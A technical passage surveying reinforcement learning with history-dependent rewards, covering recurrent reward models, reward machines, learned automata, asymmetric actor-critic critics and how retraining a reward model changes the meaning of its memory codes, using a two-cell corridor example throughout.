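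Two more recent methods use finite machines to represent the relevant history. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judge with a finite automaton. It ranks trajectory segments by how well they follow the required order of events, and a reward function is trained on these rankings. The paper proves that the resulting policy is nearly optimal for the true non-Markovian objective, under assumptions that include consistent preferences and sufficient exploration. For tasks like the corridor, such a guarantee can hold only if the policy's input reveals the relevant part of the automaton's state.

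*RM-VLM* (2026) gives the policy the memory behind its rewards. A language model turns a written task description into a reward machine, and a vision-language model recognises in images the events that move the machine between states. Because this recognition is uncertain, the system keeps a probability for each state of the machine and adds these probabilities to the environment state. If it gave an 80 per cent probability that the agent had picked up the key, the policy would receive 0.8 for "has the key". Querying the vision-language model at every step would take too much computation, so a smaller classifier trained on its labels replaces it during policy training. As in the method of Early and colleagues, the same memory determines the reward and informs the policy, but the rules in *RM-VLM* come from a written description of the task rather than from judgements of behaviour.

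## Other ways to carry the memory

A policy that takes the LSTM's memory as input can run only where the reward model also runs. The memory also often encodes differences between histories that have no effect on the rewards. A designer may therefore prefer a smaller memory, or a policy that doesn't need the reward model after training.

### The smallest memory that is enough

Take two histories $\sigma$ and $\tau$, each a sequence of past states and actions. Suppose the reward model gives the same rewards after both, whatever states and actions follow. Then no later reward depends on which history happened, and a memory can hold the same value for both. Such histories are equivalent:

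$$\sigma \sim \tau \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r(\omega \mid \sigma) = r(\omega \mid \tau) \ \text{ for every continuation } \omega,$$

where $r(\omega \mid \sigma)$ is the reward for the last step of $\omega$ when $\omega$ comes after $\sigma$.

The class of equivalent histories is a valid memory. If the same step follows two equivalent histories, the longer histories are also equivalent, because that step plus whatever follows it is a continuation of the shorter ones. The old class and the new step therefore determine both the reward and the new class. No valid memory can have fewer values, because if a reward model's memory is the same after two histories, the model must give the same rewards from then on, so those histories belong to one class. Automata theorists know this argument as the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

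While the agent in the corridor is still playing, there are two classes, one with the key and one without. An agent that walked to R five times before fetching the key is in the same class as one that went straight to L. The Charger task of Early and colleagues needs 51 classes, one for each level of charge from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Under the peak-end rule, later rewards depend on the worst discomfort so far and the latest discomfort. If people rate discomfort in whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 66 classes, since the latest rating cannot exceed the worst, while a continuous scale gives infinitely many.

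A trained LSTM rarely has one memory value per class. In the Key task, which has the same two classes as the corridor, the learned memory also varied with the agent's position. Merging the memory values into classes is awkward because learned rewards are almost never exactly equal. Treating histories as equivalent when their rewards differ by at most 0.01 doesn't solve this, because $\sigma$ can match $\tau$ and $\tau$ can match a third history while $\sigma$ and the third history differ by 0.02.

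### Reward machines

When there are finitely many classes, a finite machine can keep track of them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines such a machine with a finite set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$ and a set of terminal states. A labelling function $L$ turns each step $(s, a, s')$ into the set of events that occurred, such as "picked up coffee". The function $\delta_u$ maps the machine's state and these events to its next state. The function $\delta_r$ assigns each machine state a reward function, which scores the step $(s, a, s')$.

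For the corridor, the machine is small:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Arrival at L | Key | 0 |
| No key | Anything else | No key | 0 |
| Key | Arrival at R | End | 1 |
| Key | Anything else | Key | 0 |

The product state $(s, u)$ plays the role of the augmented state $(s, h)$. Until the machine stops, its transitions are

$$P'(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\;\mathbf{1}\big[u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s'))\big].$$

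The only difference from the augmented process is that the machine also reads $s'$, so its state can reflect a random outcome immediately. A recurrent reward model like the one described earlier receives that outcome one step later. Rens and Raskin (2020) prove in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* that every policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original problem. As with the augmented state, some optimal policy therefore needs no memory beyond the machine's state.

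Any standard algorithm can learn on the product, but an agent that knows the machine can learn faster. It keeps one table of values $Q_u(s, a)$ for each machine state. After every step, it updates all the tables, including those for machine states it was not in:

$$Q_u(s, a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_u(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\delta_r(u)(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(s', a')\Big], \qquad u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')).$$

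Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the term with $\gamma$ drops out if $u'$ is terminal. In effect, the agent computes the reward that each step would have earned in every other machine state.

Suppose all values in the corridor start at zero and $\alpha = 1$. The agent first goes right without the key and earns nothing. Under the machine, the same move with the key would have earned 1 and ended the episode, so the value of going right from M in the "key" table becomes 1. The agent then returns to M, goes left to L and comes back with the key. It has never received a reward, but going right already has the highest value in its table, so it collects the treasure on its fifth move. An agent that updated only the table for its actual machine state would still have zeros everywhere and would have to guess. In the next episode, the first move to L raises the value of going left without the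 key to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, its correct value.

This works because of the spectator condition. The environment would have moved to the same $s'$ with the same probability whatever the machine's state, so the imagined steps are as valid as the real one. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the key also opened a door, an agent without the key would find the door shut, and the update would wrongly teach it that going right with the key leads nowhere.

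With neural networks, a programmer can train a separate network for each machine state, or add the imagined steps to the replay buffer and train one network that takes the machine state as input. Toro Icarte and colleagues found the single network simpler to build and slightly better. With a recurrent reward model, a programmer could similarly take a stored step, swap in a memory value from elsewhere in the buffer, and recompute the reward and the next memory. But there are too many memory values to cover them all, and the reward model's output may be meaningless for pairs of state and memory that never occur.

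The machine can also divide the task among several policies. In the hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, each low-level policy is trained to cause one particular change of machine state and receives only the environment state. A high-level policy receives the machine state and chooses among the low-level policies. The method often learns quickly but can settle on a worse solution. For example, a policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even if a more distant one is on the way to the office where the agent must deliver the coffee.

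A finite machine cannot count without limit. Suppose the treasure paid one coin for every earlier visit to L. Three visits and four visits would lead to different rewards at R, so each count would form its own class. Limiting the length of the episode makes the number of classes finite, but the machine then needs a state for every count, and Q-learning needs a table for each state. Mood has a similar problem because a fading sum of past events can take infinitely many values. More generally, a reward machine can express exactly those rewards that depend on the history through finitely many regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition.

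### Learning the machine from comparisons

Someone still has to supply the machine. Rens and Raskin learn it with L\*, Angluin's algorithm for inferring an automaton by asking questions. The agent carries out a chosen sequence of events and records the rewards in a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns. The algorithm treats two histories with identical rows as the same machine state until a new continuation gives them different rewards, so the table tests whether histories are equivalent using a finite set of continuations. The method requires numerical rewards for individual steps, which people rarely give.

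*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces the numbers with comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, asks a teacher which of two sequences ends with the higher output, or whether the outputs are equal. The table's entries are unknowns linked by relations such as $x > y$. When the teacher reports that two outputs are equal, the algorithm merges their unknowns, so it can find matching rows before it knows any rewards. A constraint solver then picks numbers that satisfy all the relations. The teacher either accepts the resulting machine or returns a sequence that the machine scores wrongly.

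In the corridor, the empty history and "arrived at L" look alike at first because neither has just earned a reward. When both are extended with "arrive at R", the teacher prefers the sequence that began at L. The rows for the two histories now differ, so the algorithm creates a separate machine state for having the key.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct machine using a polynomial number of questions. If the teacher can check only a sample of sequences, the machine is approximately correct with high probability. These guarantees suit a scripted teacher better than a person. The teacher must never contradict itself, whereas the Bradley–Terry model allows for contradictory answers from people. The theory also assumes that each counterexample comes with its true value. The teacher compares the outputs at the ends of the two sequences, not their totals, so ordinary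 preferences between clips are not the right kind of data.

### Machines with uncertain events

A reward machine also needs a reliable labelling function, which is hard to write when the environment state is an image. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, assume that the machine is known but that the agent cannot yet recognise the events. A network assigns a probability $p_t(e)$ to each event $e$, and the system keeps a distribution $b_t$ over machine states:

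$$b_t(u') = \sum_{u} \sum_{e} p_t(e)\, b_{t-1}(u)\; \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, e) = u'].$$

As in *RM-VLM*, the policy receives these probabilities together with the environment state. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to "key" whenever the agent is at L, the probability of having the key is 0.8 after one visit and 0.96 after two. The 0.96 assumes that the two recognitions are independent, but a network given the same image twice will probably make the same mistake twice.

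*RM-VLM* trained its event classifier on labels from a vision-language model. Umili and colleagues instead trained theirs on the rewards, adjusting it at regular intervals so that the machine's predicted rewards matched those the agent received. A single reward at the end of the task gave too little information, so they used rewards that rise as the machine gets closer to a final state. On tasks such as visiting a pickaxe, lava and a door, their agents did better than agents with a recurrent network and nearly as well as agents with perfect event recognition. The gap to perfect recognition was smallest when the agent saw its coordinates instead of an image.

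The network cannot always learn from rewards which event is which. If the task is to visit three objects in any order, it could confuse the pickaxe with the door and still predict every reward correctly. For tasks with five symbols, Umili and colleagues found that, on average, 27 of the 3,125 possible mappings from events to symbols predict every reward correctly in the easier class of tasks and 6 do in the harder class, counting the correct one. This confusion does not harm a policy for the same task, because the mislabelled machine still produces the right rewards after every sequence, so its state is a sufficient memory. It causes problems when someone reuses the network for another task or reads its labels as descriptions of what happened.

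### A policy that builds its own memory

A recurrent policy can do without both the machine and the reward model's memory. It keeps a memory $z_t$ of its own, which it updates from its observations and actions. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* shows how to train this update together with the choice of actions. Let $\nu_\theta$ be the probability of the next memory value and $\phi_\theta$ the probability of the action, both with adjustable parameters $\theta$. If $o_t$ is the observation and $R_{t:H}$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the last step $H$, the gradient of the expected return $J$ is

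$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \nu_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) + \nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t)\big)\Big].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors for the environment, the memory update and the action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. This holds even if the environment depends on the entire history. The choices at step $t$ cannot affect earlier rewards, so those rewards contribute zero on average and also drop out.

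The formula treats writing to memory as one more action. In the corridor, if the policy writes 1 at L, then goes right and earns the treasure, the update makes both choices more likely in the same situation.

The method is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and some stationary points are poor. Suppose the policy writes 0 or 1 to memory at random at every step, ignores what it wrote and goes right half the time. Changing only what it writes has no effect because it doesn't read the memory, and changing only how it reads can't help because the memory contains no information. The gradient is therefore zero at a return of 0.572, the best a memoryless policy can do, although 0.81 is possible. Noise in the updates may eventually push training away from such a point.

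In experiments on five small tasks, this method outperformed two versions of Subramanian and colleagues' approximate information state, both of which learn a memory by prediction. The researchers used standard settings for those baselines, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. Their method's results fluctuated considerably on the navigation tasks, as expected with gradients based on complete returns. A critic would reduce the noise, but they know of no efficient way to estimate values over all possible histories.

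Training on reward alone may also produce a poor memory. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that in continuous control, a policy's memory needs to hold only the gradient of the value function, which measures how small changes in the state affect future cost. When they trained recurrent policies on reward in a stabilisation task, most of the memories contained no more of this gradient than a linear formula could extract from the environment state. Adding a training target taken from the critic improved nearly all of them. A reward model's memory, $h$, could serve as another such target. The policy's $z$ would learn to predict $h$ during training and could replace it afterwards.

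### What the reward teaches the memory

A policy can learn to remember something only if it encounters situations where remembering increases its reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) combines six policy networks, five of them recurrent, with exploration bonuses. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, so it must remember which steps were safe. In another, it must look for an object near the start and recall it later at a junction with two exits. The table gives success rates with no bonus and with E3B, a bonus for observations that are new within the episode.

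| Policy network | Path, no bonus | Path, bonus | Path, reward for progress | Object, no bonus | Object, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

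In the path task, the bonus helped most where the network could retain a long path. In the object task, where remembering one fact is enough, it raised the LSTM's success from chance to near-perfect. The column "reward for progress" shows runs without a bonus in which the agent also earned 0.1 for each new step along the path. An equally frequent reward for revisiting known squares reduced the success of every recurrent network to between 0.02 and 0.07. So the reward's effect depended on whether it was tied to the information the policy had to remember, not on how often it came.

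Malegaonkar and colleagues make this distinction precise with the idea of a perfect reward machine. Its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. If every machine that reproduces a task's expected return is perfect, modeling the reward captures everything the agent has to remember. The path task fails this test because a one-state machine can give a reward of 1 at the goal without recording the path. They used the perfect machine for analysis and did not give its state to the agents in these experiments.

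The path task also shows a limit of sharing the reward model's memory. The policy needs a memory to succeed at this task, but a reward model would not need one, so it would have nothing useful to share. The augmented state is enough only if the policy observes the full environment state. Otherwise, the policy also needs a memory for the hidden information.

### Giving the memory to the critic alone

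If the policy must run without the reward model after training, the critic can still use the reward model's memory during training, much as Han and colleagues gave their critic the steps of the current interval. This requires a policy separate from the critic, as in soft actor-critic. It does not work for a DQN, which chooses its actions directly from the critic's values.

Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic method. In robotics, the critic often receives the true state of a simulation while the policy receives only camera images. The main concern is whether the policy gradient stays unbiased, meaning that on average it points in the direction that increases the policy's expected return. This requires the critic's input to determine how the rewards, the environment and the policy will behave. The pair $(s, h)$ is always enough for the rewards and the environment, but whether it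 is enough for the policy depends on what the policy's memory contains.

A memoryless policy acts on $s$ alone, so a critic that sees $(s, h)$ has enough information to evaluate it. In the corridor, take the policy that goes right half the time. By the critic's estimates, going left is worth 0.217 more than going right when the agent lacks the key, and going right is worth 0.319 more when it has the key. The gradient weights these differences by the discounted number of visits, 1.68 without the key and 1.14 with it. Both products are 0.365 and they have opposite signs, so they cancel, and training stays at the best memoryless policy. Many programs don't discount the visits, and the policy then settles near a 0.55 probability of going right, as it did with complete returns.

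The policy needs its own memory $z$, however, to reach 0.81 in the corridor without the reward model at run time, and $(s, h)$ is then no longer enough for the critic. Suppose the policy records the key in $z$ on a random half of its visits to L and goes right only if it has recorded it. At M with the key, its expected return is 1 if it recorded the key and 0.68 if it didn't. A one-step critic that is given only $(s, h)$ assigns both cases the same value, so it gives no credit for recording the key. The same failure occurred with fetching the key, but here it involves the policy's memory rather than the environment.

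*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves that a critic based on the state alone is generally biased, and that its target may not be well defined. Such a critic averages over all histories, of any length, that could have led to a state, and no fixed probability distribution over these histories exists. Adding the policy's history to the critic's input provably removes the bias. The paper compares the critics on eight navigation tasks. In two of them, the agent had to visit a priest to learn which exit led to heaven, and it learned the task only when the critic had both state and history. The state-only critic did well on one of the eight tasks.

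Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that the critic can use the state and the policy's memory instead of the full history. The policy's memory determines the probabilities of its next action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, which in turn determines what the policy may observe. The observation and action then update the memory, and the same argument applies at the next step. The policy's memory alone is not enough, because different states can produce the same memory. For a policy trained on a recurrent reward model, the corresponding critic input is $(s, h, z)$.

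Louette and colleagues tested this critic in a simulated chase between two small drones, with 20 training runs for each critic and arena. It matched the final return of a critic with its own recurrent network and learned faster. It did only slightly better than the state-only critic, and only when a wall could hide the other drone, so the bias does not always do much harm in practice. They also stopped the critic's training from changing the policy's memory, because training one memory for both the policy and the critic can be unstable.

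Giving the critic $h$ may help partly by speeding up learning. In theory, a critic that reads the whole history could compute $h$ itself, because past states and actions determine it, but it would have to learn that computation. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares error bounds for critics with and without the true state after a limited amount of training. Only the bound for the critic without the state contains terms for aliasing, which grow with the difference between what the full history and the policy's memory reveal about the state. The analysis covers critics that are linear in fixed features and policies whose memory update does not change during training.

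The proofs of unbiasedness assume exact critic values and data from the current policy, so an inaccurate critic or an old replay buffer can still introduce errors. The experiments also used true simulator states, so they do not show how well a learned $h$ would work in their place.

### Language models

Unlike these agents, a language model usually has the history in its environment state already, because it chooses each word based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. If the reward model scores the same text, any memory it builds depends only on text that is also available to the policy. The language model still has to learn which parts of that text matter.

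*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* uses a chatbot as an example of a task that needs memory. A user's "yes" makes sense only given the earlier messages, and the user's satisfaction depends on the whole conversation. This is a problem for a chatbot that acts on the latest message plus a short summary, but not for one that rereads the full conversation.

The policy lacks memory only when the reward model receives information that the policy does not. A reward model might receive a user's conversations from previous weeks while the policy, a language model, receives only today's. It could then score a brief answer higher for one user and a detailed answer higher for another, although both sent the same message. The same can happen if a program shortens a long conversation for the policy but gives the reward model the full version. Giving the policy the missing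 text, or a summary that preserves what affects the reward, solves the problem without giving it the reward model's internal numbers.

### The options compared

For agents that do not reread their history, the choice of method depends largely on what will be available after training. The guarantees in the table apply to the learned return, or to the machine's rewards where a machine supplies them.

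| Option | What the policy needs at run time | Guarantee | Main cost | Dependence on the reward model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's memory as policy input | The running reward model | Some optimal policy uses only $(s, h)$ | Larger input, with irrelevant variation to ignore | Complete |
| Reward machine | The machine and an event detector | Q-learning with tables converges to an optimal policy | Someone must write or learn the machine | None, since the machine replaces the model |
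| Neural reward machine | The machine and a trained event recogniser | Same as a reward machine if recognition is perfect | Rewards must be informative enough to train the recogniser | None |
| Policy's own memory | Only the policy | Training approaches a stationary point | Noisy gradients and dependence on exploration | None beyond its rewards |
| Critic sees $(s, h)$, policy has no memory | Only the policy | Unbiased gradient with an exact critic and current data | Return no higher than the best memoryless policy's | During training |
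| Critic sees $(s, h, z)$, policy has its own memory | Only the policy | Unbiased gradient under the same conditions | The policy must still learn what to remember | During training |

Any option that uses the reward model's internals also assumes that the model's memory values keep the same meaning while the policy or critic learns from them.

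## When the reward model is retrained during policy learning

The reward model's memory values keep their meaning as long as its weights stay fixed. Early and colleagues fitted each reward model once and froze it before training the policy that used it. Most work with human preferences instead alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward function, as *Preference VLM* (2025) describes. People judge some of the agent's latest behaviour, the reward model trains on the enlarged set of judgements, and the policy then trains on the new rewards. If the policy takes the reward model's memory as input, each round of reward model training can change what that input means.

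### Why reward models need fresh judgements

A policy's behaviour changes as it learns, so it reaches situations that the earliest judgements did not cover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared reward models that received judgements throughout training with ones that received them only at the beginning. Agents trained with the early judgements alone did poorly. On the video game Pong, some of them learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became extremely long. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. These comparisons used a scripted judge, with 700 labels per run on simulated robots and 5,500 on Atari games.

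Christiano and colleagues therefore collected judgements throughout training, but roughly halved the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. On Atari games they also trained the reward model before policy training began, because a policy that starts on an untrained reward model might learn bad behaviour that it cannot unlearn.

New judgements help only if the agent does something new. Suppose the agent never carried the key to the treasure in the first corridor trajectories. A reward model that predicts zero for every step then fits the judgements perfectly. A policy trained on that model is not rewarded for fetching the key, so the next batch of judgements may add nothing.

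One remedy is to make the reward model optimistic. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that fits the reward in round $t$ by solving

$$r^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_r \big[\,\ell(r, \mathcal{D}^{(t)}) - \alpha\, J^\star(r)\,\big].$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the reward $r$ fits all the preferences $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$ collected so far, and $J^\star(r)$ is the best result any policy could achieve under $r$, relative to a reference policy. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, the second term favours one that gives a high value to untested behaviour. In the corridor, this could be a reward of 1 for reaching the treasure with the key. The policy would then try it, and the next judgement would show whether that value was right. The method is meant for language models that answer prompts, and its reward scores a whole answer, so the question of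 a changing memory does not arise.

### A new decision process after every update

The augmented process depends on the update function $\delta$, the reward function $R$ and the starting memory $h_0$, and each round of reward-model training can change all three.

Retraining a reward model that has no memory changes only the reward, so the states keep their meaning and the transitions between them stay the same. With a recurrent reward model, the same vector $h$ can also represent a different history after the update, and the same step can lead to a different next vector. The agent is then effectively in a new decision process, although its states look like the old ones.

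The change of meaning can do great damage even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose the first reward model for the corridor uses $h = 0$ for "no key" and $h = 1$ for "key". After collecting more judgements, a programmer trains a second model from new random weights, and it happens to swap the codes. It starts every episode at $h = 1$, switches to $h = 0$ when the agent reaches L, and gives a reward of 1 for the treasure when $h = 0$.

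| Situation at M | Old memory | New memory | Old policy's move with the new memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 0 | 1 | right, to R |
| With the key | 1 | 0 | left, to L |

The old policy goes left when it receives $(M, 0)$ and right when it receives $(M, 1)$. An episode now begins at $(M, 1)$, so the agent goes right and gets no reward. It comes back to M with the memory still at 1 and goes right again. Its return falls from 0.81 to 0. The two reward models give identical rewards on every trajectory, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart.

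An agent that keeps exploring can learn the new codes. Until it does, it behaves badly, and the next batch of human judgements may be about that bad behaviour.

### Why training does not fix the codes

The same thing can happen with any memory. Let $\varphi$ be an invertible function that recodes the memory as $\tilde h = \varphi(h)$. Then the model with

$$\tilde h_0 = \varphi(h_0), \qquad \tilde\delta(\tilde h, s, a) = \varphi\big(\delta(\varphi^{-1}(\tilde h), s, a)\big), \qquad \tilde R(s, a, \tilde h) = R\big(s, a, \varphi^{-1}(\tilde h)\big)$$

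gives the same rewards as the original. Return labels and preferences depend on the memory only through the rewards, so they cannot favour one coding over the other.

A given network can represent only some of these recodings, but an LSTM can represent many of them exactly. Swapping two memory units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the memory vector without changing its values. A unit can also change sign. An LSTM computes the new content $g$ with $\tanh$, and $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, so negating the weights that produce a unit's new content, along with its starting values, negates its later values. Negating the weights that read the unit's output then keeps the gates and rewards the same. A network with $n$ units has $n!\,2^n$ such versions, which is 8 for the two-unit models of Early and colleagues and about 3.7 billion for ten units. With the usual random starting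 weights, training is equally likely to end in any of them.

Retraining can even more freely change how the memory encodes information that the reward does not need. In the Key task, for instance, the encoding of the agent's position could change without affecting any reward, but a policy that relied on the old encoding could then choose worse actions.

Preferences do not fully determine the reward either, because adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change any comparison between clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues handled this by rescaling the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. Rescaling each memory value in this way would not solve the corresponding problem for memory, because the units could still change order or sign when the reward model is retrained.

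The timing of the update also matters. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model asynchronously, so new reward weights could arrive in the middle of an episode. If the reward model has no memory, no stored state carries over from the old weights to the new ones. In the corridor, however, the agent might fetch the key under the old model and have $h = 1$ just as the new model takes over. In the new model, 1 means "no key", so the agent gets no reward for the treasure. To avoid this, the program can wait until the episode ends to switch models, or rerun the new model over the current episode from its first step.

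### Learning only from recent behaviour

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they wanted algorithms that are robust to changes in the reward. They used advantage actor-critic for Atari games and trust region policy optimisation for simulated robots. Both learn from the current policy's recent behaviour and then discard that data, so they do not keep training on rewards from an old reward model. The only setting that needed adjustment was the bonus for randomness in trust region policy optimisation, which can otherwise explore too little when the reward changes.

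Discarding old behaviour solves only part of the problem for a policy that reads the reward model's memory, because the policy's weights still fit the old codes. After the swap in the corridor, a policy-gradient agent would also go right at first and earn nothing.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest a recurrent reward model for environments in which the agent observes only part of the state. Their Atari experiments used a simpler reward model that depends on the last four observations. This window is also a memory, and retraining the reward model cannot change its meaning because it contains raw observations. A policy that receives the same window has all the observations the reward depends on. However, the window is too short to show that the agent fetched a key five steps ago.

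### Relabelling old rewards

An agent that learns only from recent behaviour needs many environment steps and also more judgements. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses soft actor-critic, which reuses old steps from a replay buffer. It recomputes every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changes, because mixing rewards from different versions of the model can make learning unstable.

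In the main PEBBLE experiments, a scripted judge compared short clips of the agents' behaviour, and results were averaged over ten runs per task. With 1,400 comparisons on three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE did as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. A policy-gradient version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own true-reward counterpart, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also explores before it receives any judgements and selects its comparisons differently, so the difference between the two methods can't be attributed to relabelling alone. In a separate test that isolated relabelling on a four-legged walking robot, it improved performance significantly. Relabelling also made the early exploration useful for training the policy, because those steps received rewards from the reward model once it existed.

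The reward model in PEBBLE scores a step from that step alone. A stored step consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and only the reward goes out of date. With a policy that reads the reward model's memory, the buffer contains

$$(s_t,\; h_t,\; a_t,\; r_t,\; s_{t+1},\; h_{t+1}),$$

and the reward and both memory vectors come from the old model.

Stale memory vectors can undo the benefit of having a memory. Suppose half the steps in the corridor's buffer use the old codes and half use the swapped ones, and the agent moved at random at M throughout. Then $h = 0$ stands for "key" in half the stored visits to M and for "no key" in the other half, and the same is true of $h = 1$. The critic therefore produces the same estimates as one that sees only the cell, 0.84 for going right and 0.68 for going left. A greedy agent always goes right and earns 0. All the stored rewards in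 this example are correct, so relabelling them properly changes nothing.

### Recomputing the stored memories

One might try to repair each stored step separately by keeping the old $h_t$, treating it as a memory of the new model, and computing the reward and next memory from it. This works for the swapped codes. In a stored move to the right with $h = 1$, the 1 originally meant "with the key" and the reward was 1. Under the new model, it means "without the key" and the reward is 0. The recomputed step did not happen in the episode, but the spectator condition makes it a valid step of the new process, like the imagined steps in Q-learning with reward machines.

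The program must recompute the next memory, $h_{t+1}$, along with the reward. If it keeps the old value, the stored move from M to L still ends with $h = 1$, which now means "no key". The critic then learns that fetching the key achieves nothing, and it assigns a value of 0 to every move from the start.

With an LSTM, the shortcut of feeding the old memory vector to the new network is less reliable, because the new network may never produce a similar vector itself, and its output would then mean little. The reliable method is to rerun the new model over each stored episode from the first step, starting from the new $h_0$, and replace both the rewards and the memories.

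Rerunning the reward model on stored episodes requires a buffer that keeps steps in order and preserves the beginning of each episode. A common buffer overwrites the oldest steps first, and once it overwrites the start of an episode, the program has to drop the rest of that episode. The computation is modest for small tasks. With the 400 episodes of 100 steps that Early and colleagues used for navigation, retraining the reward model every 10 episodes would require 40 reruns and process 820,000 steps in total, about twenty times as many as the agent took. The program can process many episodes in parallel and doesn't need to compute gradients for these steps.

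Rerunning repairs the data but doesn't change the weights of the policy and critic, which still have to adapt to the new codes. They can adapt by training on the whole repaired buffer, without new steps in the environment.

### Stored states and burn-in

Recurrent agents have a related problem with their own memories, even when the reward never changes. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that train an LSTM on short sequences from a replay buffer. To process a sequence from the middle of an episode, the network needs a memory to start from. A memory saved when the agent took those steps was computed with older weights.

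The simplest choice is to start every sequence from a memory of zeros. A second is to start from the saved memory, even though it is out of date. A third, burn-in, runs the current network over the first part of the sequence to build up a memory, then trains the network only on the rest. To measure staleness, Kapturowski and colleagues compared the action values that the network computed from the replayed memory with those it computed from an up-to-date one. Starting from zeros gave the largest discrepancies. Saved memories reduced them throughout the sequence, while burn-in helped mainly near the beginning. The final agent used both saved memories and burn-in, and quadrupled the previous best result on a standard set of 57 Atari games. That result reflects the whole agent, including its distributed training, and not only how it handled old memories.

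Burn-in could also reduce computation when a reward model changes, because the program would rerun only a few dozen steps before each training sequence. But it corrects only memories that fade quickly. If an LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.9, an error in the starting value shrinks to 1.5 per cent of its size after 40 steps. A unit that has to remember a key for a whole episode needs a forget gate close to 1, and at 0.999, 96 per cent of the error remains after 40 steps. Burn-in can recover the key only if the sequence includes the visit to L.

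Kapturowski and colleagues were working with an agent's network, which changes with every training step, so recomputing the entire buffer each time would take far too much computation. A reward model usually changes only when new judgements arrive, which makes a full rerun realistic.

### Relearning a reward machine

A finite machine's state numbers are codes too, and they may change when a program relearns the machine. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) handles this by comparing what the states do. Its agent learns a reward machine and a policy at the same time, and observes a reward from the environment after every step.

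The agent begins with a hypothesis about the machine and uses it for Q-learning, with a separate table of values for each machine state. After each episode, the algorithm checks whether the hypothesized machine would have produced the rewards the agent received. If not, the episode becomes a counterexample. The algorithm then looks for the smallest machine that agrees with all counterexamples so far and continues learning with it.

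In the corridor, the first hypothesis might be a machine with a single state that never gives a reward. The agent then wanders to L, back to M and on to R, and receives a reward of 1. The smallest machine that fits this episode still has only one state, and it gives a reward for every arrival at R. The agent soon goes straight to R and receives nothing. No single-state machine fits both episodes, so the next hypothesis has separate states for having the key and not having it.

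The basic version resets all value tables whenever the machine changes. A faster version collects counterexamples over several episodes before inferring a new machine, and it transfers values between equivalent states. A state of the old machine and a state of the new one are equivalent if they give the same rewards for every sequence of events that could follow. Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent states have the same optimal values when both machines describe the task correctly. Swapping codes would do no harm in this version, because the algorithm would find that the old state 1 behaves like the new state 0 and copy the old state's table to the new one.

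The test for equivalence is strict. If a new machine gave a reward of 0.98 for the treasure instead of 1, neither the "key" state nor the "no key" state would have an equivalent in the old machine. The algorithm would discard all their values, even though the old policy would still be the best one. Learned rewards change by small amounts in nearly every round, so a version of the algorithm for reward models would have to tolerate small differences.

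Xu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, and that batching and transfer preserve this guarantee. The agent must keep exploring, the algorithm must find a smallest consistent machine each time, and episodes must last at least

$$2^{|M|+1}\,(|A|+1) - 1$$

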